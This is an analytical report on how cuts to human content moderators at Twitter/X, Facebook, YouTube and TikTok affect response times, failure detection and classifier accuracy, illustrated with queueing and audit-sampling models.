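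Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, thought the warning had probably been visible. In Stanford Law School's podcast *An Investigation into Self-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material Networks on Social Media*, he said that clearly "there's a dashboard that nobody was looking at with a red light". Stamos was a sharp critic of Musk, and he inferred this without inside knowledge of the company.

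A few of the 40 images may have been pictures that Twitter had deliberately allowed. Twitter told the researchers that the shared lists contain some false positives, which its staff filter out by hand, according to Catholic News Agency. But that would not explain why Twitter had something to fix once it heard about the problem. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* calls the episode an "apparent and now resolved regression". Even hash matching relies on people, since somebody has to decide which entries on the lists are wrong.

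It is harder to establish whether the layoffs caused the failure. Stamos blamed them, and the timing fits, but no one has published a record of when the filter broke or who used to maintain it. Well-staffed companies have similar faults. The same Stanford investigation led Meta, which had far more safety staff than Twitter, to discover that a tool for sorting reports of child abuse on Instagram was not working. Twitter also had problems before the sale. *Doe 1 v. Twitter, Inc* (Forrest, 2025), an appeals court opinion issued in August 2025, revived part of a lawsuit by two boys who accused the pre-sale company of responding slowly to reports about sexual images that a trafficker had coerced them into making.

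The departures probably did more to prolong the failure than to make it possible. Tools can break on any platform, but a full child-safety team would have had a good chance of noticing the drop in matches itself, or at least of answering an email from Stanford.

### Fewer outsiders who could raise the alarm

Twitter also closed other channels through which it might have learned of problems. The day after the sale, Musk promised a new content moderation council with "widely diverse viewpoints" and said the company would make no major content decisions or account reinstatements before the council met. Within a month, Twitter had begun to reinstate banned accounts in bulk. In December 2022 it disbanded its existing Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside organizations that advised it on content moderation. X confirmed to eSafety that no other advisory body had replaced it by the end of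 May 2023.

The advisory council would not have spotted a broken image filter, but its members knew people inside the company. The Stanford group's search for an intermediary shows how useful such contacts are when something goes wrong.

Twitter then ended the researchers' access to its data. Until 2023, academics could search public tweets through a programming interface (API) at little or no cost. In Stanford Law School's *MC Weekly Update 5/6*, a podcast episode from June 2023, Stamos said that Twitter had just cut off his group and was telling other academics to delete the data they had already collected unless they paid at least $42,000 a month. When the Observatory repeated its investigation later that year, the researchers had to collect tweets through an ordinary web browser with images switched off. They still found 81 accounts that appeared to be selling, but Stanford Internet Observatory's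 *An update on the SG-CSAM ecosystem* explains that they could no longer test for known images, so they could not tell whether the fix was still working.

### Whether users saw more abuse

The broken filter harmed the children in those images, but few ordinary users would have seen them. Hate speech is the best-studied measure of what other users saw.

Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, compiled a list of 49 terms from hateful forums on Reddit and checked that people used them in the same sense on Twitter. They collected tweets containing those terms in five random five-minute windows on each day of 2022. To discard innocent uses, they ran the tweets through Perspective, a Google program that scores how toxic a comment is. The number of hateful tweets rose sharply after the sale, while the number of ordinary tweets stayed level.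 The team also examined every October and November tweet from 195 users who had posted something hateful in those months. The share of hate terms in these users' tweets quadrupled straight after the sale, then fell, though it often remained above October's peak. Because this was a small group chosen for posting hateful tweets, the fourfold increase doesn't show what an average user saw.

The follow-up, *X under Musk’s leadership* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2025), is more useful because it covers a longer period, from January 2022 to 9 June 2023. The researchers used nearly the same method but dropped one insult about intelligence that had inflated the earlier count. They read 100 of the posts that passed the filter and found that 91 were clearly harmful. Their estimate of hateful posts in an average week rose about 50%, from 2,179 before the sale to 3,246 after it. Ordinary English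 posts grew by 8%, so hateful posts became roughly 38% more common relative to ordinary ones.

The increase varied widely by target. Posts with racist slurs rose by 42% and posts with homophobic slurs by about 30%, while posts with transphobic slurs more than tripled, from about 115 to 418 a week. The counts include only open slurs in English, not coded language, so the true weekly volume of hate speech on X was surely much larger than 3,246 posts.

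According to eSafety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism, detected 325,739 antisemitic tweets in English between June 2022 and February 2023. The weekly average roughly doubled after the sale, from 6,204 to 12,762. The rapper Kanye West made a series of antisemitic outbursts during those months, which probably account for some of the increase.

These are all counts of posts. *X-posing Free Speech* (2024), a study of how users interacted with hateful tweets, says most research on the takeover has measured surface quantities like these. X argued that post counts were the wrong thing to measure.

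### X's case

Musk held that people may post offensive things but X need not show them to anyone, a policy the company called "freedom of speech, not reach". Four weeks after the sale he announced that views of hate speech had fallen below their earlier level, but he did not publish the method. In March 2023 the company cited an analysis by the software firm Sprinklr, which found that a hateful tweet got 67% fewer views than a tweet that used a slur harmlessly. X later told eSafety that it had labelled more than 700,000 hateful posts, that a labelled post reached 81% fewer people than a healthy one, and that over a third of the users who posted them deleted the post once they learned of the label.

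X was right that the number of views matters more than the number of posts, which is why platforms measure prevalence. But its figures compare hateful posts with other posts at one point in time, while the dispute is about whether things got better or worse. The 81% figure also leaves out hateful posts that X never labelled.

Hickey and colleagues had no view counts from before the sale, so they used likes as a rough substitute. Hateful posts averaged 2.4 likes before the sale and 2.7 after it, while ordinary posts averaged 9.3 and 10.0. Hateful posts therefore got about a quarter as many likes as ordinary ones under both owners, which fits Sprinklr's finding but is no evidence that the new policy reduced their reach. Total weekly likes on hateful posts rose by 70% because there were more of them. Likes correlate only moderately with views (0.61 in the 2023 data), and some of the rise may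 come from people who had always seen such posts and now felt free to like them.

### Why the staff cuts are hard to blame

None of this shows that losing staff made Twitter more hateful. The main problem with that theory is that, in the longer study, hate speech began to rise just before Musk took over, when the safety teams were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that some users were anticipating looser rules. A US midterm election followed within two weeks of the takeover, and in April 2023 a beer company's advertisement with a transgender woman set off a surge of abuse.

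The new owner also changed what was allowed and who could post:

- **Reinstated accounts.** Press reports put the number of banned accounts that Twitter restored at 62,000. X gave eSafety a figure of 6,103, which eSafety takes to mean accounts in Australia, and 194 of those had lost their accounts for hateful conduct. X said it had assessed the risk of each reinstated account but gave none of them extra scrutiny afterwards.
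- **Rewritten rules.** In April 2023 Twitter deleted the protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. Some posts that moderators would once have removed were now within the rules, and a full team would have left them up too.
- **Musk's own interventions.** In June 2023 he overturned a staff decision to limit the reach of a documentary about transgender people. Ella Irwin, the head of trust and safety, resigned that week.

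The measurements also got worse. Twitter cut off Hickey and colleagues' data access in the middle of their research, so their data for December 2022 is incomplete, and their data for 2023 covers only one five-minute window a day instead of five. They tried to correct for this by thinning out the earlier data to match, but the period after the sale, which matters most, has the smallest samples.

Judging by X's records of user reports, the remaining moderators seem to have worked much as before, as one would expect after a 12% cut in contractors. In Australia, people reported about 865,000 cases of hateful conduct in the nine months before the sale (about 3,100 a day) and 830,000 in the seven months after it (about 3,800 a day). Moderators upheld 0.86% of the earlier reports and 0.75% of the later ones, which eSafety did not consider a significant difference. The daily increase in reports could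 mean that users were seeing more hate or that worried users had become quicker to report it.

The hate speech studies are good evidence that abuse increased under Musk, but the increase could have come from policy changes rather than cuts to review teams. The image filter's failure affected far fewer posts but is better evidence about staffing, because no policy change can explain it. Twitter never decided to allow pictures of child abuse, and Musk had called removing them his top priority. The software existed and the lists were up to date, yet the filter failed for weeks while the company seemed not to know.

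### What is known about 2025 and 2026

Information about X's safety work has become scarcer since those figures. In January 2024 the company planned to hire 100 moderators in Austin, Texas (Fortune, 2024), but moderators were the group it had cut least. There seems to be no public count of its safety engineers after May 2023, when it had 55, and no information on how many controls have owners again.

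X has also resisted regulators' requests for information. In September 2023 eSafety fined it 610,500 Australian dollars for poor answers to questions about child abuse material. X refused to pay, and eSafety took it to court. When eSafety sent six companies questions about terrorist material in March 2024, X challenged its notice before a tribunal, so the 2025 report on the replies includes none from X. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the company 120 million euros, in part for failing to give researchers access to public data. The Stanford group had that kind of access when its scanner found the images Twitter had missed.

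## How fewer reviewers lengthen the time before a failure is noticed

Twitter's moderators were still answering reports while its image filter was broken. A platform can therefore respond to individual reports at a normal pace and still be slow to discover that one of its systems has failed. Losing reviewers can slow both responses to reports and the detection of failures. Users notice slower responses immediately, but even the managers who made the cuts may not notice that failures are taking longer to detect.

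### How long a report waits

Suppose users send 80 reports an hour and reviewers can decide 100. Some reports still wait, because they arrive in clumps and some take longer to judge. In the simplest model of a queue, the mean time from report to decision is 1/(capacity − arrivals). Here that is 1/(100 − 80) of an hour, or 3 minutes.

If the company then cuts capacity by 15%, to 85 reports an hour, the mean time rises to 1/(85 − 80) of an hour, or 12 minutes. This is four times as long as before because the cut removes three quarters of the spare capacity.

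If capacity falls below 80 decisions an hour, the formula no longer applies, because the queue never reaches a stable length. At 75 decisions an hour, the backlog grows by 5 reports an hour. After a week it contains 840 reports, and a new one waits more than 11 hours. After a month the wait is two days. The company then has to hire, let software decide more cases or close some reports unread. Closing reports unread lowers the average response time, so a low average doesn't always mean the team is keeping up.

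The model treats the whole team as one very fast worker with a single queue. With a large team, reports wait less than the model predicts until the team is almost fully busy, because someone is usually free. But waits are lengthened by platforms splitting their queues by language and type of abuse, and by surges in reports after news events. Putting urgent reports first, as Meta does, makes less urgent ones wait longer.

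### X's response times

X gave eSafety its median response times for reports of hateful conduct. The median for posts rose from 10 hours before the October 2022 sale to 12 hours in the seven months after it. For direct messages it rose from 16 hours to 28.

A median is a poor guide to the worst delays, because half of all reports take longer, some possibly far longer. Region (2024), an Australian news site, wrote that users went without a response "for up to 28 hours", but 28 hours was the median, not the maximum. In the simple queue above, one report in twenty takes more than four times the median. If X's queue had behaved that way, one in twenty people who reported a direct message would have waited at least five days. The median can also fall while the worst delays grow, for instance if software closes the easiest reports within seconds and people take longer over the rest.

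X responded to reports more slowly after it cut staff, but that doesn't prove the cuts caused the delay. Its moderator numbers fell by about 13%, while daily reports of hateful conduct in Australia rose by about 23%, and either change would lengthen the queue. X had also reinstated banned accounts and lost most of the engineers who maintained its reporting tools. The eSafety commissioner said only that the cuts "coincided" with slower responses.

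The simple model doesn't fit X's figures well, either. A 13% cut would triple the 3-minute wait in the example, but X's median time for posts rose by only a fifth. The larger increase for direct messages may be based on few cases. X had no software to detect hate in direct messages, and it told eSafety that it had identified 18 hateful ones in 16 months, all through user reports.

Other platforms were slow too. Reddit took an average of 1.3 days to respond to reports of terrorist and violent extremist material, and Meta's Threads took 2.5 days, according to eSafety figures carried by Medianet (2025). These averages aren't directly comparable with X's medians for hate speech, but they suggest that belonging to a company with a large safety staff doesn't guarantee a quick response.

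In May 2026, X promised Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, that it would review reports of suspected illegal hate and terrorist content within 24 hours on average, and 85% of them within 48 hours (News4JAX, 2026). The 85% target limits how many slow cases a good median can hide, but it still allows some. If X decided 85% of reports instantly, the rest could take 160 hours each, almost a week, and X would meet both targets.

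X met the targets in its first quarterly report, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), but Ofcom was still concerned about how effectively X was removing illegal content. Measuring speed won't detect when a reviewer quickly makes the wrong decision.

### How long a fault goes unnoticed

Now suppose a software update causes the system to mishandle one decision in 10,000, and nobody complains. The company has to find the fault through its audit sample. The lag depends on three numbers:

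- **n** is how many decisions reviewers audit each day.
- **p** is the share of decisions that the fault affects.
- **q** is the chance that a reviewer who sees an affected decision recognizes the fault.

Each audited decision reveals the fault with probability pq. The chance that every audit over t days misses it is (1 − pq)^(nt), which is very close to e^(−npqt). That chance falls to 5% when npqt reaches about 3, so the company has a 95% chance of seeing at least one case within about 3/(npq) days.

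| Audits a day (n) | Chance of recognizing the fault (q) | Days to be 95% sure, if p is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 6 |
| 500 | 1 | 60 |
| 500 | ½ | 120 |

On average, reviewers find the first case in a third of that time, but a company that wants to be fairly sure of finding one has to plan for the longer figure. If its software makes ten million decisions a day, this fault causes 1,000 bad decisions daily, or 6,000 in 6 days and 120,000 in 120 days.

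Reviewers' skill matters as much as the number of audits, since halving either doubles the lag. A layoff that removes experienced people can reduce both at once. If the rules forbid reviewers from questioning a source, as Facebook Trending's did after August 2016, the chance that an audit catches a hoax (q) is close to zero, and extra audits barely help.

A company can also lengthen its detection lag without changing its response time. Suppose 90 people on a team of 100 answer reports and 10 do audits. If the company lays off nine of the 90 and a manager replaces them with nine auditors to keep the queue moving, users wait no longer than before, and a chart of response times shows no change. But only one auditor is left to do the work of ten, so the 9% layoff makes the detection lag ten times as long.

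The formula assumes that the audit sample is random and that the fault affects a constant share of decisions. A fault that starts small and spreads will take longer to find than its eventual size suggests. The formula also counts a single sighting as detection, although a reviewer who finds one bad decision may well take it for an ordinary mistake. The 60-day estimate is therefore probably optimistic.

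Detection was slow even before the recent cuts. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, Torabi, Arora and colleagues (2020) reported that reviewers at a large social network, presumably their employer, Facebook, labelled about 1,000 items a day for each policy. Some types of violation made up only 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 items, so on many days the reviewers found none.

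To get a usable estimate, the network combined up to 30 days of labels, which smoothed out sudden changes. If violations doubled overnight, a 30-day average would be only 23% higher after a week. Staff cuts lengthen this delay, which was already long for rare violations.

### Choosing what to audit

Random sampling is wasteful if the company has some idea where a fault might be. Suppose a fault spoils 1% of decisions in a language that accounts for 1% of posts. It affects 1 decision in 10,000 overall, so 500 random audits a day would take 60 days to find it. If someone already suspected that language, 500 audits a day in that language alone would find the fault in less than a day.

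Software can also help choose the sample. Pinterest's system for estimating prevalence, described in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, oversamples content that its safety models score as risky. Depending on the policy, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. An improvement of that size would cut the 60 days in the example to between 5 and 10 days.

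Using safety models to choose content for review works only if the models give risky content high scores. If they give a new kind of abuse low scores, the system will pick it less often than random sampling would, and the lag before anyone notices it will get longer. Pinterest gives even low-scoring content some chance of selection, so the abuse should turn up eventually.

The best argument that a company can manage with fewer reviewers is that software can also do the auditing. Pinterest used to have people measure prevalence monthly or quarterly, but an AI model now labels tens of thousands of items a day. At 50,000 audits a day, a model would detect the fault in the example in under a day, even if it missed a fair number of cases.

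However, an AI labeller produces false alarms. If one view in 1,000 is of content that breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly flags one harmless view in 1,000, about half of its flags are wrong. If only one view in 10,000 is of such content, roughly ten out of eleven flags are wrong at the same error rate. When Pinterest's figures jump, specialists therefore check the cases that most influenced the change before the company treats it as real. A large weekly shift also alerts a named person on call.

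Such a company could dismiss most of its reviewers and still notice many failures sooner, as long as it kept the specialists and somebody answered the alerts. But it would still be exposed to any fault the AI labeller could not recognize.

### Telling a fault from ordinary errors

Moderation software makes some mistakes every day, so auditors usually have to notice an increase in mistakes. Factories have long used statistical process control to detect such increases. One of its methods is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart, which *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) applies to AI systems. Each day the chart takes the number of errors above the normal level, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. When the total passes a threshold, someone investigates.

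For example, auditors might check 500 decisions a day and normally find 10 errors. A fault raises the average to 15. A single day with 15 errors isn't alarming, because the count often varies by 3 or more. But with an allowance of 1.5, the running total of excess errors grows by about 3.5 a day and passes a threshold of 15 in about five days.

If the company audits only 50 decisions a day, it finds an average of 1 error a day normally and 1.5 with the fault. The allowance, scaled to the smaller sample, is 0.5, which cancels out the whole increase. The total then reaches its threshold, now 5, only through a chance run of high counts, which typically takes about a month.

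Lowering the threshold would trigger the alarm sooner, but it would also cause more false alarms. In *CGR-CUSUM*, Gomon, Nelissen and Putter (2022), who tested their method on joint replacement records, warn that bad settings can cause both false alarms and long delays. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023) compared several ways to monitor a deployed model and found that a naive one gave many false alarms. Each false alarm takes up staff time, so a smaller team may be tempted to raise the threshold and accept a longer delay.

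### Who notices when the staff do not

If a company's own staff miss a failure, users are the most likely to run into it. But users don't report material they went looking for, and they can't report a friend's post that the software wrongly hid from them. At Pinterest, confirmed user reports correlated only weakly with the prevalence of violating content.

Journalists notice a failure quickly when it is public and easy to describe. The false Megyn Kelly story was on a list that Facebook showed to its users, so reporters could see it themselves. Academics can find less obvious faults, as the Stanford group did with its image scanner, but they need data from the platform and someone there who will answer them.

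Regulators can demand figures that nobody else can get, but the process is slow. In the three months after Twitter's sale, its proactive detection of child sexual exploitation material fell from 90% to 75%. The public learned this about a year after the sale, when the regulator eSafety released the figures (Medianet, 2023). X said the rate had since improved.

Ofcom, the British regulator, spent a year and a half writing codes of practice for online safety. Its chair, Ian Cheshire, told MPs that it could not measure companies' performance until it had those codes (Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Ofcom also relies on outsiders, and Ofcom (2026) lists eight organizations whose evidence about hate and terrorist content it reviewed, including the Community Security Trust and Tell MAMA.

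Outsiders have little chance of noticing some failures. In October 2021, Facebook engineers saw a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, which they eventually traced to a bug that stopped the ranking software from properly demoting harmful posts. An internal report estimated that the bug had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to possible harm, according to The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content* (2022). Each user sees a different feed, so an outsider could hardly have known that the ranking was wrong.

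Gizmodo reported that the flaw dated from 2019, began causing problems only in late 2021, and was fixed on 11 March 2022. The public heard about it at the end of that month, after someone leaked the report. Meta said it had detected the problem five times, that the increases in its internal measurements were small and temporary, and that the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on them.

### How long the known failures lasted

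| Failure | Who noticed | Known delay | How firm the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False story on Facebook's Trending list, 2016** | Users and journalists | A night to a day | Estimate; news reports differ |
| **Known child abuse images on Twitter, 2023** | Stanford researchers | About ten weeks, including the repair | **Lower bound**; the start date is unknown |
| **Less proactive detection of child abuse material at Twitter, late 2022** | Public learned from eSafety | Nine months to a year | Delay for the public; X may have known sooner |
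| **Facebook's ranking bug, 2021 to 2022** | Facebook engineers | Noticed during the first surge, then about five months to repair | Approximate; the flaw had existed since 2019 |

The contrast between Facebook's ranking bug and Twitter's image filter fits the view that failures take longer to notice after staff cuts. Facebook had a large safety staff and noticed its own problem, while Twitter had lost most of its safety engineers and needed outsiders to point out the fault. But these are only two failures, and they were very different. A company's measurements will show a surge of misinformation but may not show a broken image filter. Facebook also took five months to repair its bug, so noticing a problem early doesn't guarantee a quick fix.

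The table probably understates detection lags, because it can include only failures that somebody eventually noticed. If a safeguard broke after one of these layoffs and nobody has found out, its lag is still growing.

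## Human decisions as the measure of automated ones

An audit can expose a bad decision only if someone knows what the right one would have been, and on most platforms that person is a reviewer. Engineers use reviewers' judgments as reference labels to train moderation software, to set the point at which it acts without human review, and to estimate what it misses. The supply of labels dropped suddenly in spring 2020, when Facebook and YouTube sent reviewers home because of the pandemic.

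### Three uses for one label

Engineers can train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories, to find posts encouraging self-harm. They give it thousands of posts that reviewers have already marked as harmful or harmless, and it learns which words and images tend to go with each mark. It then gives every new post a score from 0 to 1.

Engineers still have to choose a threshold, the score above which the software removes a post. To choose it, they need labelled posts that the classifier didn't see in training. Suppose 95% of the posts scoring above 0.9 break the rule, but only 60% of those scoring between 0.7 and 0.9 do. The company might let the software remove the first group and send the second to reviewers. TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement. Software removes a video by itself only when its confidence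 is very high, and other suspicious videos go to moderators, whose decisions help improve the models.

Posts scoring below 0.7 stay up, usually without anyone looking at them. Reviewers have to label a random sample of these posts to estimate how many break the rule. The classifier's scores can't replace those labels, because a harmful post that it misclassifies gets the same low score as a harmless one.

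### What happens when the labels stop

The word "gammon" once meant only ham but later became a political insult, as Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues point out in *Hatevolution* (2025). A classifier trained before the change may keep treating the word as food until engineers retrain it on newer examples. Some users also misspell words or invent new ones to get past the software.

The threshold goes out of date too. After a celebrity's suicide, for instance, thousands of people may post tributes that mention the death. If many of the tributes score above 0.9, the software will remove them, and the share of correct removals might fall from 95% to 70% with no change to the code. Without a fresh sample to reveal the missed insults and the wrongly removed tributes, the company would still be relying on last month's higher figures.

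In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of decay. They trained a small classifier on older comments from a public collection, set its threshold to catch at least 85% of toxic comments, and tested it on comments from 2017. Missed toxic comments rose from 6.5% to 7.7% of all comments, an increase of about a fifth. About half of the test comments were toxic, far more than on a real platform, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

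The researchers also tracked several warning signs. The general mix of language barely changed, the classifier was about as confident as before, and it flagged almost exactly the same share of comments. Only the counts of identity attacks and missed toxic comments showed a problem. Both relied on human labels, so a company that had stopped labelling would have had no warning.

A harsher test used hate speech that people had written to fool classifiers. The classifier caught only 71% of it, but this time its confidence fell sharply, and a company could notice that drop without labels. Labels therefore matter most for gradual changes that affect one kind of abuse.

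Repairing the classifier took surprisingly little work. After the researchers retrained it on 800 of the new examples, it caught 85% of the hate speech, though its accuracy on all examples was still only 60%. They had chosen those 800 from a pool of 3,000 labelled examples and used half of the pool to reset the threshold, which may account for some of the gain. The repair therefore required 3,000 labels, or 25 hours of work at 30 seconds each. A few people could keep one classifier up to date, but a platform that needed separate labels for 20 policies in 70 languages would need 35,000 hours for every update.

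How often a classifier needs new labels depends on what it classifies. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside moderation, in which a classifier predicted which forum questions would attract interest. Its score fell from 0.76 to below 0.45 within a year, on a scale where random guessing scores 0.5. Retraining it every quarter kept the score much steadier.

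### Whether language models age in the same way

Large language models are trained on far more text than older classifiers, so they may cope better with new slang. The evidence that their performance decays is weaker than it first appears. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022, and most scored worse on recent hateful posts than on old ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the best of them, scored 0.76 on the old posts and 0.60 on the recent ones.

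But that score, called F1, combines precision and recall, and it drops when hateful posts become rarer, even if the model is just as good at spotting them. One small model apparently labeled every post harmless, and its scores imply that hateful posts made up about half of the 2017 sample but only 29% of the 2022 one. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores mean that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years, while the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from roughly 31% to 36%. Its training data ran to October 2023, so the study didn't test how it handles language newer than that data.

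A company that uses a language model still needs human labels to find out how good the model is. Old test sets are a poor substitute. Di Bonaventura and colleagues found no reliable relation between a model's rank on four standard hate speech tests and its rank on the dated posts.

Pinterest compares its AI labeller with the majority vote of three people before relying on it for a new policy. According to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, people then relabel a random part of the daily sample. Pinterest also retests the labeller whenever its model changes, because recall varies by more than ten percentage points from one model to another. This arrangement needs far fewer human labels than the old one. Statistical methods that combine human and AI labels can reduce the number further, but not to zero.

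### Facebook and Instagram without their reviewers

The effects of layoffs are hard to isolate because much else tends to change at the same time, as it did at Twitter. Facebook sent its reviewers home in March 2020 to protect their health, not because they had performed badly or because anyone had decided that software was ready to replace them. The following months are therefore the closest thing to an experiment on what reviewers contribute.

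Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, reported the results in *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report, November 2020* (Rosen, 2020). The table counts items the company acted on, mostly by removing them.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suicide and self-injury, Instagram** | 1.3 million | 277,400 | 1.3 million |
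| **Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram** | 1.0 million | 481,000 | 1.0 million |
| **Hate speech, Facebook** | 9.6 million | 22.5 million | 22.1 million |

Rosen attributed the falls to the shortage of reviewers. Facebook relied heavily on people to judge content involving self-injury and child exploitation, and their decisions also helped software find identical or nearly identical copies of that content. A single missing decision could therefore leave many copies online. Rosen said the remaining reviewers had focused on the most harmful material, so the harm may have grown less than the counts suggest.

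By contrast, Facebook acted on more hate speech because it had recently improved its software. It had expanded automation in Spanish, Arabic and Indonesian and improved detection in English, and made further improvements during the spring. The share of hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it rose from 89% in the first quarter to 95% in the second. Those percentages imply that users were the first to report about 1.1 million items in the first quarter and 1.2 million in the second, so nearly all of the increase came from software.

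Not every category fits this explanation. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) lists 8.6 million items of child nudity and exploitation on Facebook itself before the reviewers left and 9.5 million afterwards, while the number on Instagram halved. Losing reviewers evidently did more damage on Instagram than on Facebook, perhaps because the two services used different software.

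The recovery in the Instagram figures is the best evidence that reviewers mattered. Software improvements can explain a steady rise, but not easily a fall of 79% followed by a return to the old level as reviewers came back. The reviewers could come back within months because they were still employed. The recovery was not quite as neat as it looks in the table.

Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* explains that the company misfiled some self-injury content as violent and graphic content in spring 2020. It moved some of this content to the right category after manual review resumed in September. The real fall in self-injury content was therefore smaller than the first reports implied, though probably not by much, because Instagram's count for violent and graphic content rose by only about 300,000 in the spring quarter, less than a third of the fall. Meta also widened its self-injury rules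 in the third quarter, which would have raised the self-injury count after the reviewers returned.

The misfiled posts were a problem for labelling as well as accounting. If engineers had trained the classifier on those decisions, they would have taught it the wrong category.

A larger limitation is that these are counts of removals. A rise in removed hate speech could mean that Facebook caught a larger share of it or that people posted more, and the pandemic changed what people posted. Prevalence figures would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Facebook's first one for hate speech covered the third quarter of 2020 (0.10% to 0.11% of views), so there was no earlier figure to compare it with.

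That spring, Facebook had to stop publishing prevalence for two other categories, adult nudity and violent and graphic content. It couldn't calculate the figures because it had prioritized removing harmful material over measuring it. It also couldn't always offer appeals. When it couldn't, users could only register their disagreement, and Meta left these complaints out of its appeals count until 2022. Facebook therefore had less information about what its software missed and what it wrongly removed, at a time when the software was doing more of the moderation than ever.

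### YouTube's decision to remove too much

When reviewers leave, a company has to either keep or remove the posts that its software flags as suspicious and would normally pass to a person. Keeping them lets more abuse through, while removing them takes down more harmless posts.

YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company could have limited removals to what its remaining reviewers could check, but chose to remove more videos than that. Reviewers normally clear millions of videos flagged by software each quarter, but YouTube now removed many such videos without anyone watching them. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube knowingly accepted lower accuracy, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

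YouTube removed about 11 million videos between April and June 2020, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. YouTube reinstated about 160,000 videos, up from 41,000, according to Creator Handbook. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about a quarter to about half.

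The reinstated videos amount to about 1.5% of removals, so at least that share was wrong. The maximum is much harder to estimate, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. Many had little reason to appeal, since YouTube mostly didn't issue strikes, its formal penalties, for removals that no person had reviewed, and Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reported that 42% of the removed videos had no views. If half of all removals had been wrong, as half of the appealed ones were, YouTube would have taken down more than five million harmless videos. The true number was probably well below that, since people who know they broke the rules are less likely to appeal.

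YouTube later brought human moderators back. YouGov, summarizing a Financial Times report, says YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, thought computers couldn't match people's understanding of cultural context and nuance.

The doubling of YouTube's removals is weak evidence that its software had improved, because the company had lowered the software's threshold for acting on suspected violations. Facebook's increase in hate speech removals more likely reflects better technology, because Rosen named the languages in which detection had changed. But a lower threshold and better detection can both increase removals, so the count alone can't distinguish between them.

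### The automation share

Companies often defend cuts to review teams by quoting the automation share, the percentage of removals made by software. Suppose 2,000 videos break a platform's rules. Software removes 970, people remove 30, and 1,000 go undetected. The automation share is 97%, but recall, the percentage of violating videos that were removed, is only 50%. The table shows what could happen next.

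| | Software removes | People remove | Stay up | Automation share | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 970 | 30 | 1,000 | 97% | 50% |
| **Company dismisses the people** | 970 | 0 | 1,030 | 100% | 48.5% |
| **Software then decays** | 800 | 0 | 1,200 | 100% | 40% |
| **Company expands the team instead** | 970 | 530 | 500 | 65% | 75% |

If a platform dismisses all its reviewers, its automation share rises to 100% and stays there even as the software gets worse. Hiring reviewers who find 500 more violations makes the platform safer but lowers the share by a third.

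On a real platform, the 30 videos that people remove are probably not typical, so saving all the reviewers' wages may not justify even a 1.5-percentage-point drop in recall. TikTok sends videos with high view counts to moderators for another look, while over 96% of what its software removed in 2024 came down before anyone had watched it. If software removes 970 videos that nobody has seen, and people remove 30 that are each spreading to thousands of viewers, the people may be preventing more harm than the software.

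The reply also assumes that the software will keep finding its 970 without new labels. The 2017 comments suggest that it would find somewhat fewer each year and that the company might not notice.

### What TikTok's 97% leaves out

Elton (2026), in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, reports TikTok's statement that automated technology removed more than 97% of the 188 million videos the company took down in the second quarter of 2026. A picture caption in the same article gives the figure as 97% of TikTok's moderation, which is a different claim because moderation also includes decisions to leave videos up.

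Automated systems "detected" 97.4% of violations, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). If that wording is right, the figure may include videos that software flagged and a moderator then removed. Social Media Today reports a clearer figure for TikTok in Europe, where 94.1% of removals in the first half of 2026 happened without human review.

In the second quarter of 2025, software accounted for about 164 million of TikTok's 189 million removals, or 87%, according to The Daily Star's *TikTok removed over 16 million videos from Bangladesh*. The share was still 87% at the end of 2025 but rose to 96.7% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* and Khusoko (2026). Over the year, removals not credited to software fell from about 25 million a quarter to 5 million, while the total hardly changed.

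The totals would look the same whether better software now catches the videos that moderators used to remove, or moderators have stopped finding difficult videos and software removes more of the easy ones. TikTok's filing in California gives some support to the first, more hopeful explanation, because the company says it has begun using language models that can be more precise and consistent than human moderators.

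The share of uploads that TikTok removed fell from about 0.7% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 0.45% a year later, as uploads grew to 42.2 billion. Users may have been breaking the rules less often, or TikTok may have been missing more violations.

Even if all 188 million removals were correct, TikTok's recall can't be calculated from the published numbers, because it depends on how many of the remaining 42 billion videos broke the rules. If 0.1% did, TikTok missed 42 million and its recall was 82%. If 1% did, it missed 420 million and its recall was 31%. The automation share is 97.4% in both cases.

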